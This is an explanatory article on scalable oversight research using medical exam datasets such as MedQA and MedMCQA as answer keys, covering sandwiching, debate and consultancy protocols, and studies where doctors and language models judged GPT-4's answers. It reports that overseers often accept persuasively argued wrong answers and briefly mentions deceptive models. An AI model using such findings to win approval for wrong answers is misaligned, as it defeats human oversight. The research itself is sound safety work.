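# Medical licensing exam questions as ground truth for oversight experiments

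## Why oversight experiments need questions with known answers

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, who may be people or weaker AI models. To test a method, researchers have an overseer decide whether a stronger model's answer is right, then score that decision against a correct answer obtained from another source. Medical licensing exams and similar tests supply many questions with known answers. MedQA, a dataset from 2020, collects multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and MedMCQA, from 2022, collects questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams. Each dataset's answer key lists one option per question as correct.

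### When approval stops being evidence

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People grade or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the feedback will have to stay accurate even once AI systems pass expert level on important tasks.

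An overseer's acceptance is evidence that an answer is right only if the overseer accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If an overseer accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong answers with probability *b*, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*b*. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. An overseer who accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones raises those odds to 12 to 1, so about 92% of the accepted answers are right. An overseer who knows too little to tell the difference, and accepts 90% of both, leaves the odds at 4 to 1, so 80% of the accepted answers are right, the same as if nobody had checked them.

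Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they had weaker language models judge a stronger one. When the stronger model chose which answer to argue for, it was equally convincing to the judges whether its answer was right or wrong. Because the judges were models, the finding may not apply to people.

Some evidence also comes from studies of people, and it suggests that in medicine a human overseer may even do harm. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises an essay in the medical journal JAMA that draws on a meta-analysis of 106 human–AI experiments. Pairing people with a model improved results where the people were better than the model and worsened them where the model was better. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, quotes the essay's prediction that humans who step in to correct AI errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".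 Most of the experiments probably did not use a method designed for oversight, so they are better evidence about unaided checking than about what better methods could do.

In all these cases, the failure could be seen only because somebody knew the right answers. An overseer's own records show how many answers the overseer accepted, but not *a* or *b*. Estimating either requires first sorting the answers into right and wrong, which the overseer cannot do reliably.

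### One trial, step by step

In an oversight experiment, the model answers a question, the overseer judges the answer, and the correct answer comes from a separate source. That source can be a panel of experts or a file listing the correct letters.

Here is how a trial might run with an invented question in the USMLE style.

1. The experimenter shows the question to the model and to the overseer, and keeps the key back. The stem, which is the text before the answer choices, describes a 58-year-old man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. His lips and tongue have swollen, but he has no itching and no hives. Which substance is chiefly responsible? The choices are histamine, bradykinin, thromboxane A2 and leukotriene B4.
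2. The model picks histamine and produces an argument for it: sudden swelling of the lips and tongue is typical of an allergic reaction, and in allergic reactions certain immune cells release histamine.
3. The overseer, who has no medical training, gives a verdict. Everything in the argument sounds right, and the general statement about allergy is in fact true. The overseer accepts histamine.
4. The experimenter compares the verdict with the key, which is bradykinin. Lisinopril blocks an enzyme that breaks bradykinin down, and the missing hives point away from allergy. The experimenter records an error.

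Experimenters can learn very little from one such trial. If the model had picked bradykinin, the same trusting overseer would have succeeded without understanding the case any better. So experimenters run many trials and compare the overseer's score with the scores that the overseer and the model each get alone.

The answer key also covers only the verdict. An overseer who rejected histamine because "allergies don't affect the tongue" would get full marks despite the bad reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) object that most oversight experiments check only the verdict. They argue that if nobody checks whether the overseer found the real flaw, there is less reason to be confident that the method will work on other problems. They have experts mark the errors in long written answers, which takes far more work than reading a letter from a file. Two clinicians worked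 on each question in the MedQA part of their data and reported spending a median of 29 minutes apiece.

### Sandwiching

Most discussions of how to run such experiments draw on a design called sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task that the model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the more able group then checks the result. In Cotra's main example, people who know less about illness than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, try to get it to give the best health advice it can.

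Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an explicit research paradigm and kept the medical example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician could read, along with much outdated, debunked and uninformed writing on the same subjects. They ask whether a group of non-clinicians could prompt or train such a model to give only appropriate advice without ever involving a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They suggest that the group might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence, but add that this would not always work.

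The exercise is informative because the non-experts are barred from getting expert help. This puts them in the position everyone would be in with a system better than all human experts, with a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no sure way to confirm any single decision. Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting their approach until they believe the model is performing well. In the outer loop, the experts check whether that belief was justified, and the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method so dependable that the inner loop succeeds on the first attempt and the experts become unnecessary.

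Hiring experts for every round is expensive, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their own first experiment. Instead, they used multiple-choice questions with existing answer labels and scored the answers against those labels. Exam questions enter oversight research as this substitute for experts. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that without experts, researchers can't measure as precisely how well the model could have done under expert supervision.

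Bowman and colleagues' results are an example of a sandwich. On MMLU, a collection of questions largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, unaided participants averaged 57% and the model reached 66% at best, while MMLU's creators had guessed that a committee of experts would score about 90%. Participants who could chat with the model averaged 75%. However, they also learned the correct answer after each question, which Bowman and colleagues count as a departure from the design because nobody reveals the answers when the uncertainty is real.

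### The main protocols

A protocol is the procedure by which the overseer gets help and reaches a verdict. Chatting freely with the model, as in that experiment, is the simplest. Four others come up repeatedly in this field:

- In critique, a model writes comments on possible flaws in a proposed answer, and the overseer reads them before deciding. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw such comments found about 50% more flaws in summaries than they found alone.
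- In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the overseer may question it before deciding. The experimenter can assign the answer, right in one run and wrong in another, or let the model choose, which Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy.
- In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and the overseer picks the winner. The hope, which Irving and colleagues set out in 2018, is that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend.
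- In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels a set of questions and the experimenter trains a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The experimenter then uses the true answers to check how far the strong model has outgrown its teacher.

With the swollen-lips question, a good critique would point out that the patient has no hives. In a debate, the model defending bradykinin would benefit from mentioning lisinopril, and its opponent from playing it down. A consultant defending histamine would have no opponent, so the overseer would have to think of the right question unaided. Weak-to-strong training differs from these methods because the overseer teaches the model and never judges a particular answer. Experiments on all four methods still need the answer key at the end to score the results.

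### What a good question must offer

A question can serve as ground truth only if its answer key is correct. The overseer must not already know the answer or be able to look it up, and the model must sometimes answer incorrectly. The task should also resemble the supervision that people will actually have to do. Licensing exams looked promising on all four counts.

If the answer key is wrong, an oversight experiment will count a correct verdict as an error and can count a wrong one as correct. Exams that decide who may practise medicine need answers that other doctors will defend, and their questions normally ask for the single best option. Their keys are therefore a much stronger basis for scoring than a few annotators' opinions of a free-text answer, but they are still human judgements. Recchia and colleagues treat the MedQA key as one clinician's opinion, alongside those of the two clinicians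 they hired.

The gap between overseer and model can be hard to arrange. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety, names GPQA and QuALITY as two datasets that researchers commonly use for oversight experiments. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer by web search, so that they "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Any fluent reader with half an hour can answer a typical QuALITY question, so experimenters have to create the gap themselves. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words, and Kenton and colleagues withheld the text from the judge. Recchia and colleagues doubt that success under such artificial limits will carry over to harder problems. Medical questions don't need a time limit or withheld text, because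 laypeople lack a doctor's years of training.

The experimenter still has to check that participants know less than the model. In Bowman and colleagues' MMLU group, one of the five participants scored 84% unaided, well above the model. They excluded that person's results because an overseer who scores that high doesn't need the model, but they admit that doing so makes it harder to notice cases where the model fails to help. Participants might also find the answers with a search engine, so Recchia and colleagues confirmed that the answers to their MedQA questions did not appear on the first page of Google results as of May 2024.

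The model's mistakes matter because if it makes few, an overseer can score well by accepting every answer. With a model that is right on 95 questions in 100, this gives 95% accuracy, called the deference baseline, without demonstrating any skill. When researchers took up sandwiching, models still failed many professional exam questions, so experimenters did not need to seek out errors. With stronger models, they can select questions the model gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues assembled 319 MedQA questions, of which GPT-4 had answered 255 wrongly and 64 correctly according to the answer key. Accepting every answer would therefore give 20% accuracy, the same rate as guessing at random among five options.

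Experimenters can also produce errors by telling the model to defend a wrong answer, as in assigned consultancy, but these errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenters had assigned it. They suspect that a model's own mistakes occur on harder questions. Natural errors, which a difficult exam produces, are therefore better for testing whether a supervisor would miss real mistakes.

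Relevance was perhaps the strongest reason to use medical licensing questions. People already ask language models health questions, and most of them cannot check the answers, though a wrong one can injure them. A USMLE stem is also a short patient case, which is much closer to medical work than a trivia question.

An experiment on the real task helps show how closely exam questions resemble it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes 20 experienced primary care physicians supervising consultations without knowing whether an AI system or a clinician had conducted each one. The physicians read the case, edited the proposed message to the patient if needed, and decided whether there was enough information to send it. They were told to act as though they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. An exam question also presents a patient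 case and requires a decision, but it has no message to edit and rarely offers "not enough information yet" as an option.

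## How the questions and their answer keys are made

How far an experimenter can trust an answer key depends on who wrote it and how they checked it. The makers of the USMLE check each question extensively and have publicly described the process, but most questions in the datasets never went through it.

### The single best answer

The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) run the USMLE. According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), Step 1 tests the basic sciences behind medicine, Step 2 tests the clinical knowledge needed to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 tests the knowledge needed to practise unsupervised. Across all three Steps, a candidate answers about 1,000 multiple-choice questions and works through 13 or 14 simulated cases on a computer.

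All of NBME's multiple-choice questions now ask for the one best answer. In its guide for question writers, NBME (2021) gives the example of a 32-year-old man whose arms and legs have grown weaker over four days, shortly after a respiratory infection. He has no reflexes, but his sensation is normal. The key is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The distractors include polio and myasthenia gravis, which also cause weakness. NBME points out that experts would call each of these options somewhat likely, but less likely than the key. The format requires all the options to fit on one scale, here from the least to the most likely diagnosis.

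This kind of key records a ranking that holds only for the question asked and the options offered. NBME used to set questions in which candidates marked every true statement, but dropped them partly because experts could not agree how true a statement had to be. Reviewers often changed the keys to those questions. An overseer who sees the model's answer but not the other options has a similar problem. "Polio" is a possible diagnosis for this man, but it is wrong under the key because another option is likelier.

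NBME has two further rules that make keys easier to defend. First, a candidate should usually be able to answer the question with the options covered. Second, writers may base a question on a patient they have treated, but they should not follow the case too closely, because real patients often have confusing, atypical features. Questions for beginners present the classic symptoms, and only more advanced candidates get some atypical ones. Experts can agree on the answer partly because writers simplify the cases in this way.

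### From draft to scored question

*Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, is the fullest public account of the process. Some of its figures may be out of date, but NBME (2026) still describes the same main stages and reports having more than 400 experts on its committees.

In the 2009 account, each committee member writes about 50 questions a year in their own field, with an answer key for each. Staff editors clarify the wording and remove clues that would help a candidate who is good at tests but weak in medicine. The member then confirms the key. At a three-day meeting, members read their questions aloud, and the committee accepts, rewrites or deletes each one. It typically accepts at least 90%.

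An accepted question next goes into real exams without counting towards anybody's score. Candidates cannot tell which questions these are, so they have no reason to try less hard. After at least 200 candidates have answered, the statisticians look at two numbers. The difficulty, *p*, is the share of candidates who chose the keyed option. The discrimination index, *r*, is the correlation between choosing that option and doing well on the whole test. A common version is

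*r* = ((*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *M*₁ is the average test score of the candidates who chose the keyed option, *M*₀ is the average of the others and *s* is the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose 70% choose the keyed option and they outscore the rest by 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. Then *r* is about 0.31. In 2009 a USMLE question generally needed a *p* between 30% and 97% and a positive *r* to go forward.

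A wrong key usually distorts both *p* and *r*. In one example in NBME's guide, the key lists option B, but only 2% of candidates chose B, while 76% chose C. Among the top quarter of candidates, 91% chose C. The few who chose B did worse on the rest of the test, so *r* is −0.21. NBME concludes that the answer is almost certainly C and asks for an expert to confirm it. With C as the key, *p* becomes 76% and *r* turns positive. A question with two defensible answers can instead split the top candidates. In another example, 40% of the top quarter chose the keyed option and 43% chose one of the distractors. NBME advises against scoring such a question until an expert has reviewed it.

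These statistics measure how closely the key matches what well-prepared candidates believe. They reveal clerical mistakes and ambiguities that divide those candidates, but not errors that the committee and the candidates share, for example because both learned them from the same textbooks.

After the trial, a second committee reviews the question and its statistics, and can approve it, send it back or delete it. Today, according to USMLE, at least two interdisciplinary committees appraise every question and revise or discard material that no longer matches medical practice. Under the 2009 rules, an approved question came up for review again after three years. An official key therefore reflects a committee's judgement at the time of the last review.

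The pass standard applies to the exam as a whole. USMLE (2024) bases it on a specified level of proficiency, with no fixed percentage of candidates passing or failing. In the 2009 procedure, independent panels of experts estimated how likely a barely proficient candidate was to answer each of a set of questions correctly. After seeing how real candidates had done, they reconsidered their estimates and then made estimates for a new set. Staff turned these into a provisional pass mark, which the committee for each Step considered alongside surveys and past results. This pass mark applies to exam papers whose difficulty NBME has measured and balanced, so a model's score of 65% on a dataset of questions can't be read as a pass or a fail on the USMLE.

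### MedQA

Researchers can't get most official questions because USMLE treats its exam materials as confidential and copyrighted, and forbids candidates to reconstruct them from memory. It offers a little over 100 free sample questions for each Step, far too few to train a model.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, introduced MedQA as a collection from professional medical board exams, and they write that it mixes real exams with mock tests. Their appendix is more specific about where they got each part:

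- The 12,723 English questions came from the websites of Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, which help students prepare for the USMLE.
- The 34,251 questions in simplified Chinese came from a question bank on another website.
- The 14,123 questions in traditional Chinese came from the official site for Taiwan's national exams.

Only the Taiwanese part of MedQA has a clearly official source. The English part, which most researchers mean when they say MedQA, is best described as preparation material in the style of the USMLE. Its keys may still be good, since students who rely on a question bank will presumably complain about mistakes, and the sites have good reason to correct them. But an experimenter who uses MedQA cannot cite a committee that approved the key or a trial of the questions on candidates. Jin and colleagues describe no item statistics or answer explanations. Each record gives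 a question, its options and the correct choice.

The MedQA paper gives no human score for comparison because candidates' results vary so much, with the best earning almost full marks and others failing. MedQA therefore came without a measured expert level for sandwiching experiments.

Jin and colleagues removed duplicates and randomly divided the English questions into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. They also shuffled the options and, citing fair use, deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four. A five-option version is also in use, and Recchia and colleagues gave their clinicians MedQA questions with five options.

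The four-option version is easier to guess than the five-option one, with a 25% chance of success instead of 20%, but deleting a distractor can change a question's difficulty by more than that. If nearly everyone who gets a question wrong picks the same distractor, deleting one of the four at random has a one in four chance of removing it, and the remaining question may be easy. Occasionally the deletion will improve a question by removing a second defensible answer. In either case, difficulty figures for the original question would no longer apply, even if a preparation site released them.

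MedQA also includes text from 18 English medical textbooks, which Jin and colleagues scanned and split into 231,581 paragraphs so that a program could search them for evidence before answering. Two doctors reviewed 100 of the English development questions and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88. This is the closest thing in the paper to an independent check of the keys, but its purpose was to test the books' coverage, and a missing passage doesn't make a key wrong.

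In oversight experiments, the library could supply passages for an overseer to read or for debaters to cite, but the right passage is hard to find. The search method that Jin and colleagues tested returned complete evidence in its first 25 paragraphs for only 24 of 100 English questions. Search has improved since 2020, but the dataset still doesn't record which paragraph supports which key.

### MedMCQA and MedBullets

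*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) draws on two Indian entrance exams: AIIMS PG, which the All India Institute of Medical Sciences ran, and NEET PG, from the National Board of Examinations. In such exams, a question that separates good candidates from very good ones is useful even if it tests a fact that no ordinary doctor needs.

The dataset has 193,155 questions in 21 subjects, from biochemistry to surgery. Each question has four options and, unlike those in MedQA, comes with an explanation of the answer. The explanations show an experimenter the reasoning behind a key, and could help judge whether an overseer rejected a wrong answer for a sound reason. They are less useful for checking the keys, since whoever marked a wrong answer as correct may well have written the explanation to support it.

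When Pal and colleagues cleaned the data, they mainly checked the form of the questions. They dropped questions with missing options or no best answer, questions that depended on an image or table, and questions containing words such as "graph" or "India". They also proofread the text with Grammarly, and a person supervised the corrections. These steps make the questions complete and readable, but proofreading software doesn't detect medical errors such as an incorrect drug dose.

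How the dataset is split matters more than in MedQA, because the parts come from different sources. The 182,822 training questions come from mock tests and online practice series. The development set has 4,183 questions from NEET PG, and the test set has 6,150 from AIIMS PG, going back to 1991. Pal and colleagues split the data by exam because exams tend to repeat similar questions, and a random split would put near-copies on both sides. They also removed development and test questions whose wording was more than 90% similar to another question in the dataset. The questions researchers use for scoring are therefore more likely to come from real exams than the English questions in MedQA are. Many are also older, and an answer key from the 1990s may no longer be correct.

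The public release of MedMCQA omits the answers to the test questions, which prevents people from tuning a model to them. Researchers who want to score answers themselves therefore use the development set, usually called the validation set. Oversight experiments have little choice but to do the same, because they need the answer keys. A result "on MedMCQA" is thus normally a result on some of the development set's 4,183 NEET PG questions.

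Chen and colleagues published MedBullets in 2024. It is much smaller, with 308 questions in a four-option and a five-option version, so one answer changes a score by about a third of a percentage point. It shares its name with one of the three websites behind MedQA's English questions, which makes it more a new sample of preparation material than a different kind of source.

### A case beside a fact

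Jin and colleagues' examples from MedQA include a question about a 57-year-old man who has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months and has been falling more often. His blood pressure is under control, and some relatives have had unspecified "musculoskeletal problems". On examination, his right forearm is wasted and has weak reflexes. His right leg is stiff and shows the Babinski sign, an upward movement of the big toe when the doctor strokes the sole. The question asks which option is most likely associated with the cause of his symptoms, and the keyed answer is a mutation in the gene SOD1.

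Reaching the answer takes two steps. The wasted forearm and weak reflexes indicate damage to the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. The stiff leg and the Babinski sign indicate damage higher up, in the nerve cells that run down from the brain. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) damages both. The details about the relatives suggest that the disease is inherited, and the candidate must then remember that SOD1 mutations cause some inherited cases of ALS.

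Each of the other four options suits a candidate who has noticed only part of the case:

- HLA-B8, an inherited immune marker, goes with myasthenia gravis. A candidate might choose it on the strength of the weakness alone, but myasthenia doesn't explain the stiff leg or the Babinski sign.
- HLA-DR2, another such marker, goes with multiple sclerosis. That disease could account for the leg, but the wasted forearm with weak reflexes fits it poorly.
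- A mutation in SMN1 causes spinal muscular atrophy, which is inherited and wastes the muscles. It spares the upper nerve cells, however, and usually begins in childhood.
- A viral infection would suggest polio, which again damages the lower nerve cells and leaves the limbs limp.

These are good distractors, but the question as a whole would probably not have met NBME's standards. Its guide warns that the phrase "is associated with" is too vague, and a doctor who covered the options could diagnose ALS but would have no reason to name SOD1. Most people with ALS do not have the mutation, so this man probably doesn't either. The key is still right because SOD1 fits ALS better than any other option. An overseer who saw only the claim "this patient has an SOD1 mutation" could reasonably doubt it, and the experimenter would record that doubt as an error.

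MedMCQA's questions average about 13 words, compared with well over 100 in the English part of MedQA, and most are too short to describe a case like this. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the shorter type from a pool of datasets that includes MedMCQA. One asks which element causes "alkali disease" when it poisons livestock, and the answer, selenium, requires only recall. Another mentions a patient with a severe fear of water, but it gives rabies as the suspected diagnosis and asks only which test to run on a sample.

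An overseer needs different things to judge the two types of question. In a debate about the man with the weak arm and leg, one side can ask the other to explain the Babinski sign, and a layperson can notice if no explanation comes. In a debate about selenium and lead, neither side has anything in the question to argue from, so the overseer has to trust one of them or see a source.

### How many questions need reasoning

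Thapa and colleagues counted the reasoning-heavy and knowledge-heavy questions in 11 medical and scientific benchmarks. Reasoning-heavy questions require several steps or combining several findings, while knowledge-heavy questions require one fact. To sort the questions, the team trained a small language model on questions that the makers of another dataset, MedXpertQA, had already labelled. Of the 12,609 questions they sorted, 32.8% were reasoning-heavy, but the share varied widely between datasets.

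| Dataset | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Share reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, English test set | 440 | 833 | 65.4% |
| MedMCQA | 3,826 | 357 | 8.5% |
| MedBullets | 7 | 301 | 97.7% |

The overall figure is weak evidence about medical exams in general because it depends on how many questions each dataset contributes. MedMCQA supplies a third of the total, and without it the share of reasoning-heavy questions rises to about 45%. The total also includes MedBullets twice, once with four answer options and once with five.

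The figures for single datasets are more useful, but they are approximate. On 100 held-out questions, the classifier agreed with the MedXpertQA labels 81% of the time. The distinction is also hard for people, since two medically trained annotators disagreed with each other on 18 of the same questions. A simple model that used only a question's word count reached 72%, so the classifier may sometimes treat a long question as a hard one. This could inflate the figure for MedQA, though it's unlikely to explain the whole gap between 65% and 8.5%.

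In 2020, Jin and colleagues checked 100 English development questions by hand and found that 98 described a patient and only two asked directly for a piece of knowledge. Together with the 65% from Thapa and colleagues, this suggests that roughly a third of MedQA's questions describe a patient but depend on a single fact. Some of the clinical detail in these questions is there for realism, and an overseer gains little by reading all of it carefully.

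Researchers who want to test debate or critique should therefore consider question type when they sample from these datasets. In a random sample from MedMCQA, more than nine in ten questions would test whether the overseer believes an unsupported statement. Thapa and colleagues have published their sorted questions, so researchers can choose reasoning-heavy ones or report results for reasoning and factual questions separately. Reporting both is probably better, because overseers will also have to judge plain facts.

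## What happened when people and models judged answers to medical exam questions

Strict oversight experiments on medical exam questions are rare. In the most detailed one, part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had doctors, and then language models, judge a GPT-4 model's answers to MedQA questions. A second project led by the same two researchers tested whether laypeople could catch a model's mistakes in surgery, law and an invented language. In both projects, people accepted many wrong answers, even when they had plenty of time to check.

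### Doctors who saw the argument but not the key

Recchia and colleagues call their set of 319 hard MedQA questions Adversarial MedQA. GPT-4's answers usually discussed all five options, so the doctors could read its case for the option it chose and against each alternative. They did not see the answer key, but they could look up anything online. If they thought GPT-4 had chosen wrongly, they had to explain the flaws in its arguments for that option and against the one they thought was right. If they thought it had chosen correctly, they noted any faults in its reasoning. This is close to open consultancy, except that the doctors could not question GPT-4.

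One doctor, whom the study calls Clinician 1, judged all 319 questions. Clinician 1 was an international medical resident who had passed the MRCP(UK), a British postgraduate exam. Each question also had a second judge, drawn from a pool of nine other doctors. Most of the nine worked in the UK, but one was an international surgical resident who had passed all the USMLE exams.

Clinician 1 chose the keyed option on 52% of the questions, and the members of the pool scored between 51% and 59%. These scores are well above the 20% expected from guessing, but low for people with medical training who typically spent about half an hour on each question with internet access. Unfamiliarity with American practice may explain part of the shortfall, though the resident who had passed the USMLE scored only 57%, on 35 questions. The way the questions were selected also made them unusually hard. And since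 every doctor had GPT-4's text available, the study can't separate the difficulty of the questions from the persuasiveness of GPT-4's arguments.

The reported percentages allow a minimum estimate of how often the doctors chose GPT-4's answer when it disagreed with the key. Clinician 1 chose GPT-4's answer on about 201 questions. GPT-4's answer matched the key on only 64 questions in the whole set, so Clinician 1 chose an answer the key marked wrong on at least 137 questions, or 54% of the 255 that GPT-4 got wrong. For the pool, the same calculation gives at least 108, or 42%.

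On 97 questions, neither doctor chose the answer given in the key. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and reported their later results on the other 222. They suggest that both doctors may have answered a hard question incorrectly, that the key may be wrong, or that British and American practice may differ.

The reported figures also imply that GPT-4's answer differed from the answer key on 95 of these 97 questions, and that the two doctors agreed with each other on about 79. When two doctors pick the same option and the key marks it wrong, the key may well be wrong, and selecting questions that a strong model "gets wrong" tends to pick out questions with wrong keys. But both doctors could read the same argument from GPT-4, usually for an option the key marks wrong, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could have produced the same agreement.

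### A warning partway through

For the first 149 questions, the doctors did not know that Recchia and colleagues had selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4. For the remaining 170, the researchers told them that the model did rather poorly on this set, getting only 20% right according to the key.

| | First 149 questions, no warning | Last 170 questions, after the warning |
|---|---|---|
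| Clinician 1 chose GPT-4's answer | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Clinician 1 chose the keyed answer | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| Pool chose GPT-4's answer | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| Pool chose the keyed answer | 53.7% | 54.1% |

After the warning, Clinician 1 agreed with GPT-4 less often and with the answer key more often. If the warning had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference as large as either of these about 3 or 4 times in 100. The evidence is modest because it comes from one doctor, who had also practiced on 149 questions by then. The pool's figures hardly changed.

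After being warned that GPT-4 was right on only one question in five, Clinician 1 and the pool both still chose its answer more than half the time. Such a warning gives the overseer reason to doubt every answer but doesn't help them tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Clinician 1 may have responded by checking more carefully. Some of the doctors may also have doubted the answer key, perhaps correctly on some questions.

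The share of questions that counted as reliable also rose, from 63% of the first 149 to 75% of the last 170. Unless the later questions were easier, the filter depends partly on what the doctors believed about the model. Researchers who use doctors to screen an answer key should probably not show them a model's answer first.

### Rejecting a wrong answer and naming the mistake

Recchia and colleagues next set up a direct comparison between doctors and models on the 222 retained questions. GPT-4's answer was right on 62 of these and wrong on 160. The judge read the question and the answer, decided whether the answer was correct or flawed, and described any error. For the human baseline, a doctor who had not worked on the dataset judged each question alone. The comparison uses four measures:

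- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The doctors reached 57.7%, or 128 of 222.
- Recall is the share of GPT-4's right answers that the judge accepted. The doctors accepted 57 of 62, or 91.9%.
- Specificity is the share of GPT-4's wrong answers that the judge rejected. The doctors rejected 71 of 160, or 44.4%.
- Error identification is the share of wrong answers for which the judge described the same mistake as a clinician had when the team built the dataset. The doctors managed this on 43 of the 125 answers scored, or 34.4%.

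The doctors therefore accepted 92% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones. Their approval was weak evidence that an answer was right, since only 39% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 28% of all GPT-4's answers to these questions. Their disapproval was much better evidence, since 71 of the 76 answers they rejected were wrong. An experimenter who reported only the 57.7% would miss this difference.

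Accuracy is also misleading here because most of the answers were wrong. A judge who rejected every answer would score 72%, better than the doctors and three of the five language models did in the first version of the study.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Error identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, one per question | 57.7% | 91.9% | 44.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 45.0% | 100% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
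| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 62.0% | 98.4% | 47.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 66.7% | 93.5% | 56.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 83.3% | 95.2% | 78.8% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 84.2% | 100% | 78.1% | 66.2% |

All the judges had high recall, accepting nearly all the right answers, but they differed in how many wrong answers they caught. Llama accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers, while o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each accepted about a fifth. GPT-4o accepted a share close to the doctors'.

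Llama rejected 24% of the wrong answers but named the clinician's error in only 5%, so at most about a fifth of its correct rejections came with a matching explanation. For o3-mini, that share is at most 85%. Scoring only verdicts would give Llama full credit for its correct rejections, most of which it could not justify.

For the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues added newer models, and OpenAI's o3 came out well ahead on these questions. They report its verdicts as an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of accepted answers that are right:

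F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The doctors' precision was 39% and their recall was 91.9%, which gives an F1 of 0.55. The best model reached an F1 of 0.94 and named the clinician's error in 80% of the wrong answers.

These models may have done better than doctors for reasons other than skill at supervision. Strong models can answer most MedQA questions without assessing GPT-4's argument, and they may have seen these questions in training. Judges are scored against the answer key, so a doctor who correctly disagrees with it loses a point. The baseline measures doctors working alone, and Recchia and colleagues note that several clinicians together might have done better.

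The scores for error identification are less certain than those for verdicts. A Claude model graded each judge's description of the error by comparing it with one clinician's description. When an answer had several faults, a judge who found a real one could therefore be marked wrong because the clinician hadn't mentioned it. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the model may favour certain ways of describing an error.

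The spread between models is useful because researchers can run a sandwiching experiment entirely with models if they have a weak one that needs help, a stronger one that still makes mistakes, and trustworthy labels for scoring. Recchia and colleagues recommend error identification on Adversarial MedQA as one suitable task. They argue that a dataset can serve this purpose even after the best models have mastered it, because the overseer and the model it supervises can both be weaker. They also point out that a deceptive model might make different errors from GPT-4's, which were all natural here.

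### Surgery arguments, sentence by sentence

*FindTheFlaws* includes a second medical dataset, CELS Surgery, that marks where arguments contain errors. Its 55 questions come from a surgery textbook for students on clinical placements, and each offers two answers. Recchia and colleagues had both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argue for each answer, which gave 220 arguments, half of them for the wrong answer. A surgical resident and a UK general practitioner then checked every sentence for claims that were illogical, untrue or misleading.

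Both reviewers found fault with 598 of the 2,383 sentences, and neither found fault with 1,306. They disagreed about the other 479, a fifth of the total. Half the arguments defended a wrong answer, but both reviewers found fault with only a quarter of the sentences. If the arguments on both sides were about equally long, roughly half the sentences on the wrong side, or more, contained no error that both reviewers recognised. A layperson who checks such an argument one claim at a time will keep finding true claims, such as the statement about histamine and allergy in the swollen-lips case.

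Three more clinicians checked the sentences in 20 of the arguments. Where the two reviewers had agreed, the majority view of the three matched theirs on 91% of sentences. The majority caught 35 of 39 flawed sentences (90%), while single doctors caught 44% of wrong answers in Adversarial MedQA. The tasks differ in too many ways to credit the higher rate to checking sentence by sentence. The surgery questions had two options and weren't selected for difficulty, three people voted on each sentence, and the comparison left out sentences the reviewers disagreed on. The best models did about as well as this panel.

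The surgical resident agreed with the official answer to every question, but thought that two questions had a better answer that wasn't among the options. Recchia and colleagues marked both questions so that other researchers can exclude them.

### A second look at an early success

Unlike the doctors in *FindTheFlaws*, the overseers in sandwiching are not experts. The best-known result with non-experts was encouraging. In Bowman and colleagues' MMLU experiment, people with a model's help outscored both the model and people working alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts to find out how the people with a model's help had done it.

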